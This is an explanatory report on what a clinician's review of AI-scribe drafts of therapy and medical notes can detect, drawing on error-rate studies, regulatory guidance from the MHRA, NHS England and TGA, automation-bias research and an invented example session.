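# What a clinician's review of AI-generated session notes can and cannot detect

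## How an AI-generated session note is made and what the clinician signs

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a clinical note from the recording. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, which makes it the clinician's own record. Hospitals and general practices adopted these tools mainly to reduce the hours clinicians spend on paperwork, and online therapy companies now offer them to therapists too. With older dictation software, clinicians composed the note themselves and spoke it aloud, whereas an AI scribe composes it from the conversation with the patient.

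The sign-off consists of reading, correcting and signing the draft. Vendors, health services and regulators rely on it as the safeguard against mistakes in the draft, so it matters which mistakes a reader can see. Most of the evidence comes from general medicine. McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues acknowledge in *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* that research on generative AI in mental health care is still limited.

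### One session, from sound to draft

This section uses an invented session to illustrate the steps. Tom, a 36-year-old electrician, has his eighth session with his therapist, Ruth, by video in early June. His mother died in March. He spends about thirty-five of the fifty minutes talking about her and about a voicemail from the hospital that he has never played. When he mentions the voicemail, he cries, then says nothing for most of a minute. He spends about five minutes on an argument with his foreman. He also tells Ruth that he missed three doses of sertraline, an antidepressant, this week, and that his brother is drinking a bottle of wine most nights. Ruth asks whether he has had thoughts of ending his life. "Once, in April," he answers. "Not since." Near the end, she suggests a daily thought record (a written log of upsetting thoughts), but sees him wince and drops the idea. They agree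 that he will play the voicemail with his sister in the room.

The software receives only the session's audio. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review written for clinicians, describes a chain in which each stage works only on the output of the stage before it. Tom's tears and his wince are therefore lost before any text exists, unless Ruth mentions them aloud. Anything she thought but didn't say is lost too. The finished note doesn't show that any of this is missing.

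Speech recognition software then converts the sound into a transcript. Several strings of words can fit the same stretch of audio, especially where people interrupt each other, speak fast or use clinical terms, and the software outputs a probable one. "Not since" is two quiet syllables. If the software misses them, the transcript includes the thought in April but omits Tom's statement that nothing followed. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits in which transcription was worse for Black patients than for White patients.

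From the note alone, a clinician can spot a mishearing only when the result is absurd. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 medical consultations, some recorded and some written for the test, through three commercial AI scribes. Under a strict standard, they found at least one failure in roughly a third of the notes. One note gave a patient's home temperature reading as 13.7°C, which any clinician would query. Another recorded Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, as cetirizine, an antihistamine. That looks like a mishearing, and someone reading only the note would have no reason to question it.

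Some therapy takes place by text message, which requires no speech recognition. Talkspace, the online therapy company whose staff wrote the study by McCrudden and colleagues, uses video, audio and messages. It removes names and other identifying details from the session text before sending it to a language model. This protects the client, but it could in principle make it unclear which of two relatives a sentence was about.

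The software must also work out who said what, and it can transcribe every word correctly but attribute the words to the wrong speaker. In Kuhn's example, a clinician's question reappears as the patient's statement. In Tom's case, that error would turn Ruth's question about suicide into something he volunteered. The software can also confuse the people being described. Fox and colleagues found a grandmother's cancer recorded as the mother's, and the brother's drinking could just as easily be recorded as Tom's. "Drinks a bottle of wine most nights" is an ordinary line in a therapy record, so it wouldn't look wrong.

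Next, a language model writes the draft. It builds the text piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation based on the transcript and instructions about the kind of note to produce. Talkspace also gives the model the client's existing treatment plan, so a draft for session eight can borrow from what the therapist wrote weeks earlier. This step allows the most freedom because the model condenses several thousand spoken words into a few hundred written ones. The draft may leave out the missed doses. Kuhn lists other changes that arise at this step, including denied symptoms recorded as present, overstated certainty and too much weight on secondary concerns.

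AI-generated drafts can also miss retractions. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately retracted it and chose a wrist brace instead, but drafts from two of the three products recorded the thumb splint as applied. All the instances came from that single consultation, so they show that the mistake can happen, but not how often. A draft could make the same mistake with Ruth's abandoned thought record.

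Finally, the text has to go under headings. Many medical notes use the SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), in which the "objective" section records what the clinician observed. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three products filled in physical examination findings for telephone consultations, where a physical examination is impossible. In one case the clinician had said aloud that they would normally do an examination at this point but couldn't. Therapy notes often have a similar section for the client's appearance and behaviour. A template with that section might well produce "calm and cooperative" for a man who had been crying, although Fox and colleagues tested only medical consultations. That error would be harder to catch than a physical examination by telephone, because readers expect a therapy note to describe the client's manner.

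Suppose that Ruth receives this draft:

> Client reports work stress following a conflict with his foreman, and continued grief over his mother's death. Drinks a bottle of wine most nights. Reports suicidal thoughts. Calm and cooperative throughout. Plan: daily thought record; client to listen to hospital voicemail with his sister.

The draft note is short and tidy, and it reads as if a clinician wrote it. Kuhn warns that this fluency may discourage the scrutiny the draft needs.

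### How therapists use the drafts

At Talkspace, a therapist can request a draft note after a session if both therapist and client have consented to the tool. The therapist must then review the draft and make at least one edit, and the software asks for one if the therapist tries to submit the draft unchanged. McCrudden and colleagues followed the tool for about a year, during which more than 1,500 therapists used it for over 286,000 notes. After the full launch, 94% of full-time therapists and 72% of contract therapists used it in an average week.

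The compulsory edit shows only that someone changed the text, and changing a comma would presumably be enough. McCrudden and colleagues also measured how close the submitted notes were to the drafts, using the Dice-Sørensen coefficient, which is twice the amount of material that two texts share, divided by the total amount in both. The weekly average was 93%. It could be that high because the drafts were good or because the therapists read them lightly. The coefficient cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not compare the notes with the session. It also gives little weight to short corrections, even important ones. If Ruth adds three words to a 300-word draft to restore "not since April", the score, counted in words, is 600/603, or 99.5%.

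The company had also aimed for high similarity, and its developers revised their instructions to the model until the average score stayed above 90%. About 98% of therapists' ratings were positive, but rating was optional and covered only around one note in ten. These results are good evidence that therapists like the tool and keep using it, but weak evidence that the notes match the sessions.

### The progress note and the therapist's private notes

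Ruth signs a progress note, the part of Tom's record that other clinicians and insurers may rely on. Many therapists also keep private notes on what a client said and what they made of it. United States health privacy law, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), calls these psychotherapy notes. The Military Health System's *Psychotherapy Notes* (2019), a page for the American military's health services, defines them as notes that document or analyse the contents of conversation in a counselling session and that the mental health professional keeps separate from the rest of the record. The definition excludes medication, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of diagnosis, functional status, treatment plan, symptoms, prognosis or progress. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psychotherapy Notes under HIPAA* gives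 the same list and treats everything on it as part of the ordinary medical record.

Tom's missed sertraline thus belongs in the progress note, while Ruth's hunch that his anger at the foreman is really anger at himself, for not visiting his mother in her last week, belongs in her private notes. *Remember to Keep Psychotherapy Notes Separate From Patient's Medical Record* (Psychiatric News, 2016) explains that the private notes have greater legal protection against disclosure only if they are kept separate. An AI scribe works from the whole conversation, including the intimate parts, and a wordy draft can put details in the progress note that the therapist would have left out, so Ruth has to check for these as well as for errors.

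If Ruth jots down her own account in her private notes before she opens the draft, she can also compare the draft with a record that the software did not produce.

### Kinds of error, and where each can be seen

The terms below classify the ways a signed record can go wrong. The first three apply to a single note. Cumulative drift occurs across a series of notes, and a silent model change is more a cause of errors than an error itself.

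| Term | Meaning | In Tom's record |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Something in the note that is false or that nobody said | The brother's wine recorded as Tom's; the thought record listed as the plan |
| Omission | Something that mattered in the session and is missing from the note | The missed doses; "once, in April, not since" |
| Altered emphasis | True statements weighted, ordered or worded so that the note gives a different picture of the session | The foreman comes first and the mother second |
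| Cumulative drift | Small changes that add up over successive notes until the record departs from the case | By session fourteen the record describes a man in treatment for work stress |
| Silent model change | A change to the model or its instructions that nobody announces to the clinician | From July, Ruth's drafts stop mentioning medication |

A careful reader who was not at the session could catch some errors from the note alone. Examples are the 13.7°C temperature and a physical examination in a note marked as a telephone call. Some of the drafts that recorded the thumb splint as applied also contradicted their own plan section. Even an omission is occasionally noticeable. One product that Fox and colleagues tested tended to drop the clinician's stated diagnosis but keep the advice that followed from it, which left the plan without a reason.

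Most of the faults in Ruth's draft can't be found by reading the draft alone. A stranger would see nothing wrong with the wine, the missing sertraline or the order of the first sentence. Those errors appear only when someone compares the note with a reference record, which can be the clinician's memory, her own jottings, the transcript or the recording. Each reference record has its own gaps, so the choice of record affects which errors the comparison can reveal. A transcript made by the same speech recogniser repeats the recogniser's mistakes, so a draft that faithfully follows a wrong transcript will pass the comparison. An audio recording establishes what Tom said but doesn't capture his wince. Ruth remembers the wince, at least on the day, but she may remember less by the end of the week, after seeing twenty other clients.

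The remaining errors lie in the pattern across many notes. Opening one note with the foreman is a defensible choice, but opening six in a row that way changes the subject of the therapy. Changes in the software are even harder to detect from a single note. If Ruth's drafts stop mentioning medication in July, no single draft will show that anything has changed. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier from any of the three products, so they labeled their notes by date.

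Before signing, a therapist ordinarily reads a single note and checks it only against her memory of the session. She is well placed to catch contradictions and absurdities, but how many false statements and omissions she catches depends on her memory and attention. She cannot detect drift or model changes unless she goes back to earlier notes.

### How much regulators rest on sign-off

On 29 July 2026, Great Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which states that a scribe that solely transcribes or summarises a clinical conversation is not a medical device. The MHRA decides this by the product's intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer claims for it in its labelling, instructions and advertising. A summarising tool is for administration, but the same tool would be a device if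 its manufacturer advertised that it guides diagnosis.

All five of the MHRA's examples of products that are not devices include clinician review. In the example closest to Ruth's case, the clinician reviews the summary and corrects it as needed before it goes into the patient's record. The MHRA's contrasting example, an agent that saves its transcripts without review and then orders tests on its own, is a device. Because that agent does both, it is unclear how the MHRA would treat a scribe that saved its notes without review but took no further action.

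Errors in the draft do not by themselves change whether a product counts as a medical device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce known hazards, including invented text, through design before they rely on warnings, but it says that unintended outputs do not inherently create a new intended purpose. Its guidance does not cover the safe use of products that are not medical devices, and it refers readers in England to NHS England, which runs the health service there.

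NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, tells organisations that adopt these tools to assign a Clinical Safety Officer, complete a data protection impact assessment, and document hazards under DCB0160, the clinical safety standard for organisations that deploy health software. They must ensure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. They should also audit notes continually and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Suppliers must meet a companion standard, DCB0129, whether or not their product is a medical device. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to secure contractual rights to manage changes in a product, "including at AI model update milestones".

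Under the same letter, users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the tool's output. Both NHS England documents also identify automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs, as a risk. The audits and monitoring are there partly because this bias can cause a clinician's review to miss errors. A therapist in solo private practice has no board or safety officer and must rely on their own review of the note.

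Doctors have objected to the MHRA's decision. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* describes it as a departure from earlier NHS guidance, which required suppliers to register as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, to join the national supplier registry. According to the BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics argue that the ruling endangers patients and leaves doctors to vouch for the accuracy of tools they haven't been taught to evaluate. The MHRA's reading of the legal definition is sound, but that definition concerns a tool's purpose and does little to address the critics' concern about the accuracy of summarising scribes.

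Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) draws nearly the same line. It previously exempted scribes that transcribe and translate "without performing analysis or interpretation", according to GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*. In July 2026, *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation from within the TGA, still listed analysis and interpretation of the conversation as a feature of a medical device, but treated summaries for clinician review as exempt. On its own page, the TGA now exempts scribes that add no clinical content or suggestions beyond what the health professional explicitly stated.

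The newer wording is easier to apply, since any summary interprets to some degree. It covers a tool that proposes a diagnosis, but leaves unclear how to treat a draft that puts the foreman before the mother, which adds nothing but changes the impression the note gives. The TGA comes close to addressing this in its example of a scribe that drafts letters, which stays exempt because it assigns no clinical significance to the information, "including selecting relevance from a patient's history". But reducing fifty minutes to one paragraph requires deciding what was relevant. The TGA, like its British counterpart, holds the health professional responsible for the accuracy of what enters the record.

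## How many errors reviewers correct

Studies of AI scribes report three quantities that are easy to confuse. The error rate is the share of drafts that contain an error. The amount of editing is how much of the text clinicians change before they sign. The catch rate is the share of the drafts' errors that the reviewer corrects, and it is the only one of the three that measures what review detects.

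In Ruth's draft from the eighth session, the three can easily differ. The draft has at least six faults: the brother's wine, the missing sertraline doses, the undated suicidal thoughts, "calm and cooperative", the abandoned thought record, and the foreman's place at the front. If Ruth rewrote the sentence about grief in her own style, reworded the plan and struck out the thought record, she would change much of the text but correct one of these six faults. A colleague who only inserted "brother" before "drinks", and "once, in April, none since" after "suicidal thoughts", would change six words and correct two.

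To calculate a catch rate, a researcher has to identify the draft's errors independently of the reviewer and then check which ones remain in the signed note, and few studies do both.

### How often drafts are wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians, about three-quarters of them in family practice or internal medicine, used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The project team asked each physician to assess 20 drafts from their own visits. Most assessed fewer, and together they assessed 356, or 4.7% of the notes.

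Physicians answered a short survey about four kinds of problem. A hallucination was something the software made up that nobody had discussed. An accidental inclusion was something discussed in the visit that the draft misstated or attributed to the wrong person. Both are commission errors. An omission was anything the physician would have included if they had written the note without the AI. Bias meant including or leaving out information in a way that might expose a vulnerable group to unfair treatment. The physicians also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

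| Problem | Drafts affected, of 356 | Rated 4 or 5 for potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The 23 errors rated 4 or 5 were in 19 drafts, or 5.3% of those assessed. The physicians rated the other 119 errors between 1 and 3. They had no concerns about 242 drafts and found at least one problem in the rest, roughly a third. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious. About one in five hallucinations was rated 4 or 5, compared with one in nine omissions.

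Some of the examples would look familiar to a therapist. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, the same mistake as attributing his brother's drinking to Tom, and got a 2. A draft that left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a medication change got a 4. Another contained advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given, and the physician rated it 0. A 0 counts as "no concerns" in the published totals, so the percentages in the table exclude errors like that one. A therapist might well rate it higher, because the advice implies that the client has a substance abuse problem.

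These figures probably undercount the errors. The physicians compared the drafts with their own memory of the visit, not with a transcript. Half of the assessments began more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. If a physician had forgotten that a patient mentioned a supplement, a draft that left it out would have looked complete, and the survey would have recorded no omission. Physicians would probably miss the same errors in the survey that they miss at sign-off. The 18% is therefore closer to the share of drafts in which a physician notices an omission when asked than to the share that contain one.

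The count could also be too high. The survey named each kind of error, which may have made the physicians more attentive than usual. And an omission was anything the physician "would have included", so some of the 64 may reflect personal taste.

The transcript-based audit by Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, slightly fewer than the 18% at Davis. The two studies applied very different standards, so the closeness of these figures could easily be a coincidence and is weak evidence against an undercount. The AI reviewers in the audit were instructed to reject any supposed error they could defensibly refute. When the researchers re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under a lenient instruction, the share of candidate errors that the reviewer accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

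Having two kinds of reviewer check the same notes is more informative. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's preprint, by Bergman and colleagues, in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's extra findings may be false alarms, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't give the share of faulty notes that clinicians catch. Still, with a fourfold gap, the clinicians could have missed many errors.

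Surveys of users also leave out the errors that users don't notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 general practitioners (GPs) in the United Kingdom, 141 of whom were using an AI scribe. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation, and about a third said errors occurred often or always. Most considered the errors moderate at worst, but 14% considered them significant to critical. In addition, 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. GPs can only report correcting errors they noticed, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all errors they caught.

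The respondents were early adopters, and 86% of them used the same product, Heidi Health, so the figures may not hold for other tools. Many said errors were more common when several people were in the room (38%) or the patient had a complex medical history (35%). Both conditions are routine in some kinds of therapy, and couples sessions, for example, always have at least three speakers.

### How much clinicians change

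At Davis, the scribe's vendor also measured editing as the number of word-level changes divided by the number of words in the final note. Note-level figures were available for only 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 of the notes (14.9%) unedited. Editing varied widely by physician, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%.

A third of drafts had a problem, and 15% went through untouched. Some physicians may have signed faulty notes without reading them properly, but the data can't establish this because nobody linked the assessed drafts to the editing figures. The 143 untouched notes could all have been good ones. For the same reason, Taylor and colleagues give no catch rate. They sensibly suggest watching for changes in the share of unedited notes as an early warning that physicians are becoming less vigilant. A sudden rise at a clinic would be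 worth investigating, even though a single unedited note doesn't prove that a physician was careless.

Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and only two came from psychiatry. Of the 713 edits examined, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication. These edits concern clinical facts, but they didn't necessarily correct errors.

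Some of the clinicians' edits corrected errors. One draft listed the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed "one pump" to 500 mg. Another edit made a correct statement more specific by changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", a type that starts in one part of the brain and resists treatment. Guo and colleagues also saw clinicians soften a diagnosis to "likely", turn patients' phrases into medical terms, and shorten or reorganise the text. Another analysis, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), concluded that clinicians mainly compress and organise the software's drafts. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that billing and legal scrutiny also drive edits.

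In the GP survey, the most common answer was that 10–30% of documents contained errors, yet 41% of users said they corrected nearly all of their AI-generated documentation. Different people may have given these two answers, but it seems likely that a lot of this correcting is also rewording.

Comparing drafts with final versions can't reveal errors that reviewers left in, because those errors appear in both. The similarity score at Talkspace has the same limitation.

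### Errors planted by researchers

One way around the problem is to put known errors into the drafts and see which ones reviewers fix. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients' online portal messages. The figures here are second-hand, taken from PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and from a shorter account in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), a companion to their audit.

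Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked whether the errors remained.

On average, the twenty physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 physicians, so one unusually difficult case can't explain the average. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Yet 90% of the participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

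The study covered only twenty physicians, four faulty drafts and one hospital system. Different errors could have produced a very different number. Presumably, fewer than 13 doctors would have missed a more obvious error, such as an instruction to take a hundred tablets.

The study also looked at replies to patient messages, not session notes. A physician checking a draft reply compares it with the patient's message and the chart, and has no conversation to remember. Ruth spent fifty minutes with Tom, and she may well recall that it was his brother who was drinking. This could push her catch rate well above a third for the things she remembers clearly. But the physician can reread the patient's message, which is only a few lines long. Ruth has to check a paragraph against her memory of fifty minutes of talk, and a passing remark about three missed tablets is easy to forget.

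The simulation may also have affected how the physicians behaved. They could have been careless because no real patient was waiting for the reply, or more careful than usual because researchers would examine their work. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, few clinicians in live trials of drafted replies used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent, whereas the simulation gave every physician a draft every time. Scribes are closer to the simulation in this respect, since a therapist who uses one regularly starts most notes from a draft.

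Studies under other conditions have found higher catch rates. *CARE* (2026), a preliminary study with three clinicians, tested software that flags possible errors in medical summaries. Clinicians who had the source document beside them, unlike a therapist who signs from memory, found 50.4% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues cite this figure and call it an optimistic upper bound.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites much more encouraging research, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper doesn't specify whether the reviewers were the clinicians who signed the notes. Speech recognition errors may also be easier to spot than a language model's, because a wrongly transcribed word often makes its sentence nonsensical, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to appear in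 fluent sentences.

None of these figures comes from therapists checking notes of their own sessions. A catch rate of one third is a reasonable working assumption for session notes, but a particular therapist's rate could be considerably higher or lower.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the under-checking of machine output that NHS England warns about, may explain why experienced doctors miss two errors in three. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, explains that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it in the use of software that advises doctors.

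The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

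A scribe could build trust in much the same way. If Ruth's first thirty drafts are good, she learns that a quick read is enough. When she later misses something, no one tells her, so nothing corrects that lesson. Having a draft also lets her check whether anything looks wrong instead of asking herself what mattered in the session, as she would if she wrote the note from scratch. That makes it easier to overlook the missing sertraline.

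But the mammogram experiment used a one-line suggestion, while a session note is several paragraphs long. Fluent, confident writing may make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no studies that tested this directly.

An experiment at NYU Langone Health in New York more closely resembles the review of notes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 hospital admissions, each with two summaries of the patient's stay, one written by a physician and one by AI. Residents (doctors in training) spent ten minutes on the patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether a physician or AI had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

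Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. They judged that the version originally written by a physician had fewer invented or erroneous statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, that the AI version had fewer in 19, and that there was no difference in 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI versions were more complete. But the summaries that the residents had edited less had somewhat more errors. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians under time pressure to make more documentation errors.

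This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody counted the errors before the residents started editing. The AI summaries may have had more errors to begin with, and the residents may have caught the same share in both sets. The residents didn't know which summaries came from a computer, so trust in computers can't explain the result, but the polish of the text might. Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". The tool ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may also stop looking for them.

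Review also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. The most common workload in the GP survey was 26 to 30 patients a day. Editing 28 drafts would take just over two hours, yet clinicians adopt these tools to save time. A therapist with six clients a day would need 27 minutes, so a careful review is more practical for her, though each of her notes covers a much longer conversation.

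### What this means for 1,000 notes

The number of notes that a clinician signs with an error still in them depends on the error rate and the catch rate. If 18% of drafts contain an omission, as at Davis, that is 180 of every 1,000. A clinician who catches one third of those corrects 60 and signs 120 that are still incomplete. The table repeats the calculation for other catch rates. The last column covers only drafts with a serious error, which make up 53 of every 1,000 at the Davis rate of 5.3%.

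| Assumed catch rate | Omissions corrected, of 180 | Notes signed with an omission | Notes signed with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 45 | 135 | 40 |
| One third | 60 | 120 | 35 |
| One half | 90 | 90 | 27 |
| Nine tenths | 162 | 18 | 5 |

The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Reviewers may well catch serious errors more often than trivial ones, in which case the last column is too pessimistic.

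A bigger problem with the 180 is that it counts only omissions that physicians noticed when a survey asked about them. These are probably the more noticeable ones, so a reviewer might catch more than a third of them. But the drafts must also have contained omissions that nobody noticed. No one knows what share of the drafts with an omission the Davis physicians recognised, but if it was half, the real number would be 360 in 1,000, and a reviewer who caught one third would sign 240 incomplete notes.

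A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week would sign 1,000 notes in about 40 weeks. If 120 of those notes had an omission, the therapist would sign three incomplete notes a week. Most of the omissions would be minor, like an irrelevant appointment, but a few would be more serious, like the missed sertraline.

At a rate of 120 in 1,000, each note has a 12% chance of entering the record with an omission. Over fourteen sessions, the chance that at least one of Tom's notes does so is about 83%, assuming that general medicine's error rate applies to therapy and that each note's chance is independent of the others.

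## Checking what the note says against what happened

A clinician can catch a false statement more easily than an omission because the statement is on the page, and she was in the room and can judge whether it's true. But she will only stop to check it if something about it strikes her as wrong.

### False statements in therapy notes

In March 2025, ClearHealthCosts, an American health news site, published therapists' complaints about Note Assist, the AI scribe that the therapy platform Alma offers its members. One therapist wrote that a note recorded past child sexual abuse and a medical condition, neither of which the client had experienced. Another wrote that a note portrayed the client as a child abuser. A third said the tool kept adding substance abuse and suicidal issues to notes, and sometimes stated that the session had covered no interventions.

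The only source for these details is a transcript of posts on Alma's internal forum. ClearHealthCosts, which reported them, did not name the therapists, and its article doesn't mention anyone comparing the notes with recordings. The evidence that something went wrong is much stronger. Alma and its supplier, Upheal, confirmed in a joint statement that one section of the affected notes had contained inaccuracies about what therapist and client discussed. They dated the problem to early December 2024 and said they had fixed it in under two business days. They did not confirm the claims about abuse.

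The companies also said that the problem affected roughly 1% of all the notes Note Assist had ever produced. Alma was publicising the tool by the summer of 2024, and if therapists used it at a steady rate from then until the statement, 1% of the notes would be two or three days' worth. The affected notes presumably came from a short period, so a large share of the notes produced over a few days in December may have been faulty. This estimate is rough because use probably grew over those months.

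KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI generated progress notes in psychotherapy* (2026), an opinion piece, mentions "one reported case" of a note that falsely documented childhood sexual abuse. It may well be the same case, so it shouldn't count as a second one.

If a client's note describes trauma the client never mentioned, the therapist might also worry that the software has mixed up two clients' files. NovoPsych's *Inaccurate Information and AI Hallucinations*, a help page for the company's own scribe, warns that notes can include plausible content that isn't in the transcript, but says none of it comes from another client. Alma's staff gave a similar explanation on the forum and called the error a hallucination. In both cases, the company's statement is the only evidence therapists have.

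The therapists who complained had caught the errors. Most therapists would know whether a client had ever disclosed sexual abuse, so a false report of it stands out. The posts can't show how many others signed notes with less startling errors, and it would be difficult to find out now. Alma says its system automatically deletes the data behind a note once the therapist finalises it, so the note can then be checked only against the therapist's memory and any notes of their own.

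Talkspace's figures have a similar gap. Therapists there could rate a note after submitting it, and McCrudden and colleagues report that therapists marked 275 of 30,519 rated notes (0.9%) as inaccurate. But a therapist who deleted one false line and liked the rest would probably still have given the note a thumbs-up. Measuring how often drafts contain false statements requires comparing them with what people said in the session.

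### A count based on transcripts

Fox and colleagues compared AI-generated notes with what happened in 142 medical consultations, using AI models for most of the checking. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves and planted details that AI scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Three commercial scribes produced 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. One product used transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, while the other two used audio.

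An AI model then searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a specific kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898. Two models from different companies compared each of these with the full note and transcript, and were instructed to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 findings remained, and 177 of the 565 notes had at least one (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

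Several findings can describe the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings amount to about 265 distinct errors. In 388 of the findings (63%), the note got something wrong or included something that nobody said.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One of them, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 that she saw. The samples included 13 findings that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Either the models were rejecting real errors or the clinicians tended to agree with any finding they were shown. The headline figure depends heavily on the standard for accepting a finding, and under a lenient standard nearly every note had an error.

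The rate also depends on the material, and was 43.4% for notes from the British recordings and 13.5% for notes from the ten consultations that the researchers wrote without planted traps. None of the consultations involved a real patient, and none was a therapy session. The scribes had no patient records, so they had to get names and dates from the conversation. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

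Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so they can't tell whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do. They cite a scribe vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI-generated notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. That study relied on a single yes-or-no question, so both figures are hard to interpret, but clinicians clearly write false statements too. Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. They did not use its products in the study, and they released their findings and methods so that others can check them.

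Most importantly for sign-off, no clinician reviewed and signed the notes, so the 31.3% figure is for drafts. A careful reader might have corrected many of them.

### What gives a false statement away

A clinician can recognise a false statement when it contradicts something else in the note, the patient's existing record, or her memory of the session. The table lists eight of the groups that Fox and colleagues sorted their findings into. The last column is a judgement about where each error could be noticed, which Fox and colleagues did not test.

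| False statement in the note | Findings | Consultations | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The patient's record |
| A calendar date in place of "yesterday" or similar | 44 | 17 | Memory; the appointment date |
| Examination findings from a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | Memory; the appointment type |
| A planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Memory; the lack of a result in the record |
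| Invented or altered details of symptoms | 28 | 12 | Memory |
| Advice that nobody gave, or a denial nobody asked for | 20 | 8 | Memory |
| Options under discussion recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | Memory; the prescribing record |
| A retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | Memory; sometimes the note's own plan |

Contradictions within a note are the easiest errors to find. The draft that recorded a grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's contradicted its own history section. The physical examinations recorded for telephone appointments are almost as easy to find, if the reader can see that the appointment was by telephone. A therapy note could contain a similar error. Tom's session is by video, so if the draft described his walk as steady, Ruth would know she had never seen him stand up.

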